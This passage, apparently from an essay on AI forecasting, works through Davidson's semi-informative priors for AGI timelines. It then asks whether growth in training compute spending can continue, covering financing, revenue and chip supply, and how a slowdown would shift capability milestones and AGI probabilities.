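The human-lifetime version has also become less plausible. In 2022, Google's PaLM passed the amount of compute that was supposed to give even odds of AGI, and the largest models have since used far more.

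### The combined forecast

The table gives the range Davidson reports for each trial definition. The high estimates combine a high first-trial probability with fast input growth, except when trials are defined as calendar years, where input growth doesn't affect the estimate.

| Trial definition | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
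| Researcher-year | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The late start-time is 2000 or, for compute, the point when developers could first afford to run a brain-sized system. Using it adds more in the researcher-year row than in the calendar-year row because fast growth means more failures in the decades after 1956, and a late start excludes most of them.

Davidson combines the definitions by weighting each one, then adjusting the weights for the failure to build AGI by 2020. Definitions under which AGI had a high chance of arriving by then lose weight. That chance was about 39% under his main compute method and 18% under the calendar-year definition. If a forecaster gave the two equal weight in 1956, compute would have 43% of the weight by 2020.

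In his final forecast, he starts with 30% on each definition and 10% on AGI being impossible. He also assumes that the largest run in 2036 will cost $1 billion. This gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2100 and an 8% chance by 2036. The 2036 figure falls to 1% with his cautious settings for all the inputs and rises to 18% with his aggressive ones.

### Where the capability record could enter

Davidson's forecaster never learns what AI systems can do, so she would give the same probability of AGI whether capabilities soared or stayed flat after the 2010 surge in compute.

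So the mismatch between inputs and capabilities has no direct effect on this forecast. It matters only if someone outside the thought experiment uses it to decide how far to trust the compute definition, which assumes that larger training runs drive progress towards AGI. If capabilities responded only faintly to a surge in compute, that would count against the assumption.

A simple version of the calculation shows how much this could matter. Davidson's central estimates become 4%, 8% and 13% once he allows for half a virtual success in the compute version. With a weight of one third each, they average 8.3%. Suppose the forecaster thinks the mismatch is twice as likely if compute is not the main driver. Her odds on the compute definition fall from 1 to 2 to 1 to 4, and its weight drops from a third to a fifth. If the other two definitions share the rest equally, the average is

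(2/5 × 4%) + (2/5 × 8%) + (1/5 × 13%) = 7.4%.

Even dropping the compute definition altogether would lower the average only to 6%. A factor of two is probably too large, because few capability records around 2010 were good enough to show a break if one occurred, and several explanations of the mismatch allow compute to be important.

Davidson uses one capability result in the compute version, the 44-fold gain in efficiency on ImageNet, to compare compute with research, though he concedes that his rules don't strictly allow it. A forecaster could adjust this comparison instead of the weights. If one doubling of research were worth ten doublings of compute instead of five, the main method would give 4.4% in the cautious spending case and 8.1% in the aggressive one. Adjusting both the comparison and the weights in response to the same evidence would count that evidence twice.

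Capability evidence fits poorly into the framework's weights, as 2024 shows. Progress sped up that year while training compute kept growing at its old pace, which suggests that compute in the largest run isn't the only driver. But a forecaster who responded by cutting the weight on compute would lower her probability of AGI in response to faster progress. She would do better to treat the framework's result as a starting point and update it directly on the capability evidence, as Davidson intends.

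### Reviewers' objections

Robin Hanson, one of four academics named as reviewers in Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, complained in his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) that readers of less-than-ideal papers have to "dig deep" to find key assumptions. For example, half of the 15% estimate for compute comes from methods with a late start-time, a choice that is easy to miss in the final number.

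Another objection from the reviews is that a single probability can't show how unsure a forecaster is. Someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about the coin may both say 50%, but they should respond differently to new evidence and perhaps make different decisions. Davidson replied that combining several forecasts into one probability suits someone who wants the best average outcome, but may not suit someone who mainly wants to avoid serious regret. He also says in the report that precision beyond one significant figure isn't meaningful. By that standard, the difference between 8.3% and 7.4% in the reweighting example is barely meaningful.

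### A constant chance per trial

The framework gives every trial the same underlying chance of success, although AGI was harder to build in 1957 than in 1970. Researchers may also need several breakthroughs in sequence, each of which changes the chance of the next. Davidson accepts that this assumption is false but argues that it has little effect on the result.

If the simple model makes early success too likely, one remedy is to start counting later, once success has become possible. Another is to split AGI into several independent tasks, all of which researchers must complete. The split makes early success very unlikely and moves probability to later decades. With the chance of AGI in the first hundred years held fixed, the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% with one task to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. In simulations where researchers must finish the tasks in order,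 the yearly chance of success after about fifty years was within a factor of two of the simple model's.

Finally, he argues that the trials are just a convenient way to produce a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take. Using other reasonable distributions with similar inputs should change the result by less than a factor of two. He calls this argument inconclusive.

His first two replies handle steady changes in difficulty better than a break in returns. The compute version assumes that a 1% increase in the largest run was worth as much in 2015 as in 1985, and the framework has no input for a change in returns. Each later trial should count for less if the surge after 2010 produced less progress per order of magnitude, as Garfinkel suspected, and the trials since 2024 should count for more if developers began to get more from each order of magnitude that year.

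### No measure of the distance left

The models with several tasks agree with the simple one partly because the forecaster doesn't know how many tasks remain, and there may be only one. If she knew that three independent tasks remained, each unsolved after 64 years, her forecast would be much lower. Even with Laplace's optimistic first-trial probability of 1/2, each task would have a 20% chance of completion by 2036, and all three together would have a 0.8% chance.

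Davidson deliberately leaves out evidence about how close AI is to AGI, because people disagree about it and he wanted a starting point that didn't depend on their answers. He acknowledges that this makes his near-term probabilities too high, since AI systems in 2021 were clearly far from AGI. To correct for this, he suggests that readers rule out AGI before some later date. Ruling it out until the end of 2025 lowers his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

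The same omission could now make the framework's numbers too low. If no one builds AGI by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version will count 70 failures with ten years left, and its central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 will be 10/379, or 2.6%, down from 4.2% six years earlier. The estimate would be the same if AI had not improved at all since 2020.

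## Can the growth in spending continue, and what follows if it stops?

When Davidson's framework measures trials in compute, its forecast depends mostly on how long compute keeps growing fast, which depends largely on money. At a growth rate of 3.5 times a year, the cost of training rises a thousandfold in about five and a half years (ln 1,000/ln 3.5). An economy growing at 3% a year expands by 18% in that time.

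Developers rarely publish the cost of their largest training runs. Extending earlier estimates to 2026 gave a cost of $1 billion to $4 billion per run, which we can roughly check against data centre prices. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front, and the largest sites today are close to that size. Buying GPT-4's training hardware cost about twenty times as much as using it for the training run. At the same ratio, a run at a $38 billion site would cost about $2 billion, which is within the estimated range.

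Starting from $2 billion, the cost of the largest run would reach $2 trillion by mid-2032 and exceed the world's yearly output by the end of 2035. If the starting figure is wrong by a factor of ten, these dates move by less than two years.

### Earlier forecasts of a slowdown

In 2018, Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost roughly $10 million, including preliminary runs. Compute was growing tenfold a year, while its price fell tenfold only every four to twelve years, so costs rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of national output. At that rate, companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in five to six. Specialised chips that made computation a thousand times cheaper would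 delay these limits by only three or four years.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) extended the same OpenAI trend in its 2022 report, also called *AI and Compute*. CSET calculated that one model would cost more than US GDP in June 2026, or in May 2027 if compute per dollar doubled every two years. By the end of 2025, a single model would need every GPU in every cloud data centre for three years. CSET's summary adds a third obstacle, the "traffic jams" that arise when very large models pass data among many processors.

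Also in 2022, Epoch AI repeated Carey's calculation with the slower trend that Sevilla and colleagues had found. It gave 75% weight to the trend lasting about eight more years, 20% to twelve and 5% to eighteen. In each case, growth would then return to roughly the pace of Moore's law.

| Forecast | Assumed growth in compute | When the limit was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey | 10 times a year | 2022–2024, or 2028 at the latest | Growth slowed around 2018 |
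| CSET | 11.5 times a year | By 2026, perhaps already under way | That trend had already ended, and growth continued at 4 to 5 times a year |
| Epoch AI | 4 times a year | Most likely about 2030 | Compute is close to the projection so far |

Carey and CSET were right that the trend they examined couldn't last. But it ended when the largest runs cost around $10 million, a two-thousandth of Carey's limit for a company. Even today's largest runs probably cost about a tenth of that limit. Carey said his figures were upper bounds. Budgets set the latest date at which a trend can end, and this one ended much earlier for other reasons.

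The slowdown was also milder than readers of either forecast might have expected. CSET thought future progress would rely less on massive increases in compute and more on efficient methods and narrower applications. It called $2 billion a very high price for one model, though a nation-state could afford it. Four years later, companies are probably paying about that much.

### How much room is left

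A developer can make its largest run grow faster than the industry's total spending by concentrating resources in it. It can raise the run's share of its research compute, its own share of the world's AI compute, and AI's share of the world economy. All three shares start low. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the final training run takes about a tenth of research compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Total investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output.

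Suppose the run's share rises from a tenth to a half, the developer's from an eighth to three-eighths, and AI's share of the economy from 1% to 5%. These ceilings are invented, but under them spending on the run could grow 75-fold, enough for about three and a half years at the current rate.

OpenAI's share of the world's computing power is already rising. Its computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. If the two largest developers started with 20% of the total and kept growing fourfold a year while the total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. The limit on their growth could come sooner, because Epoch AI finds that the computing power of new chips sold is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total slowed to that pace and the two developers' growth did not, they would reach 80% in three years.

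After that, developers could keep increasing their compute fourfold a year only if chip production grew as fast. Performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, so investment would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $19 trillion in 2030, around a sixth of world output. Epoch AI calls the growth in compute "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". It doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, because the stock of chips can keep growing for years even if investment stays flat, and companies can train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

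Other analyses put the end of fast growth at a similar date. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all stay on trend until 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or power among the most credible reasons they might not. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and that repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would then take until about 2050.

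### Who is paying in 2026

Most of the money comes from a few large cloud companies, often called hyperscalers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year, up from about $640 billion planned in January. Some of this spending is not for AI.

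Until recently, these companies could pay for the expansion from their cash flow. Epoch AI compared the four and Oracle from mid-2023 to early 2026 and found that capital spending grew by about 70% a year, while cash from operations grew by 23%. If both trends continue, spending would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026, though a different starting date or a seasonal adjustment can shift that date by about a quarter. Oracle has already passed that point, while Microsoft would reach it only in 2028. At Amazon, the cash left after capital spending fell to $1.2 billion in the twelve months to March 2026, from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to the technology news site TNW (2026). All five companies are still profitable because their accounts spread the cost of equipment over its working life.

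They are making up the difference with outside money. By June, the five had raised $255 billion in 2026 by borrowing and issuing shares, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, as Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports. The Bank estimates their total potential exposure, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, at just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

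The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes stress in one area more likely to spread to others. The Bank doesn't predict that investment will stop, and it credits AI investment with supporting global growth. But it also reports rising interest rates and repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn.

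One recent deal shows how suppliers can take on their customers' risk. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed AI chips that Anthropic will lease for five years, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Broadcom, which profits as more of these chips are used, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of that debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt and wanted 8.5% on the rest. Another $15.2 billion was raised for five data centres for Anthropic, with Google backing the rent.

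Anthropic announced the plan when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, so Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The deal is good evidence that lenders will fund a young company with fast-growing sales, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a downturn, when a supplier could lose orders and have to honour its guarantees at the same time.

Critics think the money could run out sooner. *AI Capex Arms Race*, a credit-style analysis of company figures up to February 2026, compares the build-out to a leveraged buyout, in which a buyer borrows to acquire a business and repays the debt from its earnings. A buyout fails if the business earns too little or too late, or if borrowing becomes more expensive. Borrowing costs have already risen. The analysis also cites David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia, who estimated that AI needed $600 billion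 of yearly revenue to justify its infrastructure, when it was earning $50 billion to $100 billion.

### Can revenue pay for it?

Revenue has risen a great deal since those figures appeared. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Their combined revenue had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. The paper also cites an estimate of almost $200 billion for the whole generative AI market. That is still a third of the revenue Cahn estimated was needed, and investment has grown since he made his estimate.

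The developers' own compute bills look easier to cover. Anthropic had more than $11.5 billion in revenue in the second quarter (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*), and it spent about $6 billion on compute. Its compute spending rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, but its annualised revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, or about $16 billion a quarter.

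OpenAI's position is weaker. According to TNW's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*, Anthropic made its first profit while OpenAI's loss grew faster than its revenue. OpenAI also cut the prices of two recent models after business customers moved some work to cheaper Chinese ones. Such competition could keep revenue down even if people use AI much more.

If sales keep tripling every year, they can pay for most of the growth in training costs. But the size of the economy limits how long sales can triple. According to a calculation by You and Bye, which they don't offer as a forecast, AI revenue growing threefold a year would match today's world economy in about six years. Either growth will slow before then, or AI will have reshaped the economy and raised the limit on its own funding.

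They also give a reason to expect a slowdown much earlier. The jump in sales in 2026 may be a one-time gain from coding agents that became good enough for everyday work in late 2025. ChatGPT brought a similar burst in 2023, and OpenAI's annual growth then slowed from more than tenfold to threefold.

### Chips, power and construction time

For now, physical supply seems to be a tighter limit than money. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. By May 2026, the price of renting GPUs had risen about 30% that year. Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside companies delivered capacity late.

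The largest sites are also growing more slowly than training runs. The biggest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would increase the capacity of the largest site 2.5-fold in fourteen months. Training compute would grow 6.5-fold in that period if it grew 5-fold a year. To sustain that growth, unless another site grows faster, developers will have to run training for longer, spread it over several sites, or give a larger part of each site to one run.

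In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long projects of different sizes take from plan to use.

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
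| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new, advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in spending adds about a year to a project's lead time. Investors unsure of their returns will want to see how one stage performs before they pay for the next, so longer projects delay every later stage. The trend at the time implied that a developer would own a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI expected this around 2035 because of longer lead times.

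OpenAI's spending on compute had been growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. That growth has since sped up, and Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. The forecast slowdown hasn't yet appeared in OpenAI's budget, though Microsoft's delays are an early sign of it.

Even if growth in a developer's total compute slowed to 2.2 times a year, its training runs could keep growing 5 times a year for a while. A training run's share of the total would rise 2.3-fold each year, from a tenth to a half in about two years. A chart of training compute would therefore show the slowdown later than a chart of spending.

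### What a slowdown would do to capabilities

Whitfill and colleagues worked out how a slowdown in compute would affect METR's time horizon. They begin with two assumptions:

Y = F(AC) and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ.

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is the compute used for experiments, and A is algorithmic efficiency. In the first equation, the horizon depends only on effective compute, the product AC. In the second, algorithmic progress depends on experiments, with β setting how quickly new ideas become harder to find and λ setting how much running more experiments helps.

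Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so A must grow at λ/β times the rate of E. With compute growing as fast as it is now, the model settles into this pattern within months.

If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, and

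growth rate of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute.

Here γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

One forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025. Those plans imply that compute growth stays on its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. Models would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

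Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after growth slows. If growth halves after two years, a milestone four years away on the old trend takes six years, and one eight years away takes fourteen. If returns to compute also fall as models grow, as some of the evidence suggests, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

The assumption about experiments matters most. By leaving out labour, the model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their successors' algorithms fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until such a process begins. When they add human researchers to the model, using estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

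Their version with labour also gives an estimate of how much AI would have to help. Suppose compute growth fell from 0.7 to 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. By their estimates for OpenAI, research labour would then have to grow about 20-fold a year to keep the time horizon on its old path, while the company's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. AI agents might make up the difference for a year or two, but probably not for a decade, because they need chips too.

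Growth in the time horizon has sped up without faster growth in training compute, so the dates in the forecast are probably too late. A slowdown in compute growth could still cause delays, but they would be relative to a faster trend.

### A temporary surge brings probability forward

The same reasoning applies to the probability of AGI. Suppose training compute keeps growing at its post-2010 rate for four years, to the end of 2030, and spending then stops rising. Compute would then grow only through better chips, by about 0.17 orders of magnitude a year at the current pace of improvement, which happens to be its growth rate before 2010. In the compute version of Davidson's framework, this means 147 trials a year for four years and 39 a year for the following sixteen.

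The first four years contain 588 trials and the next sixteen contain 624. A fifth of the time therefore holds about 48% of the trials. With the first-trial probability used earlier, 1 in 6,300, and about 5,000 failures by the end of 2026, the formula gives these results:

| Growth in compute from 2027 | AGI within 4 years | AGI within 20 years | Share of the 20-year probability in the first 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
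| Slow throughout | 1.4% | 6.5% | 21% |
| Fast for 4 years, then slow | 5.0% | 9.7% | 51% |
| Fast throughout | 5.0% | 20.6% | 24% |

The share in the middle row is slightly above 48% because each failure makes success on later trials a little less likely.

A forecaster who learns that the surge will end after four years should cut her estimated probability of AGI within twenty years by about half but keep her four-year estimate unchanged, so a larger share of the remaining probability falls in the near term. Even a temporary surge makes AGI more likely over both periods than slow growth throughout would.

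It also means that if the surge ends and no one has built AGI by 2031, the chance of someone building it in the following sixteen years is only 5.0%, the same as for the previous four. She should then expect a much slower yearly pace than in the 2020s, even if capabilities had improved impressively until then.

A financial crisis could also end the surge earlier. If spending stopped growing after one year, the chance of AGI within twenty years would be 7.3%, slightly higher than if growth had been slow throughout. Companies would keep the chips they had installed, but a crisis severe enough to close data centres would lower the chance further.

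### When the argument fails

The trials count equally only if returns to compute don't fall as spending rises, and Garfinkel suspected that they do. If returns fall by a factor of 147/39, just enough to offset the faster growth, the 588 trials count as only 156, the number in four ordinary years, and the four-year probability drops from 5.0% to 1.4%.

If returns stay that low after spending levels off, the next sixteen years also add little probability. The twenty-year probability drops to 2.8%, less than half the figure for slow growth with normal returns. About half of that 2.8% still falls in the first four years.

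Returns have risen since 2024, but part of the gain came from a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning, so returns may not stay this high until 2030.

The argument also fails if AGI is held up by something other than compute, such as a new idea that researchers could find without large experiments. In that case, they would make no more attempts in four years of heavy spending than in any other four years. Davidson's calendar-year version gives a 1.1% chance of AGI within four years and 5.1% within twenty, so about a fifth of the twenty-year probability falls in the first four years.

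Giving the compute and calendar versions equal weight yields 3.0% and 7.4%, with about 40% of the probability in the first four years. If finding the missing idea takes large experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume for algorithmic progress in general, more of the probability belongs in the years when compute is growing fastest.
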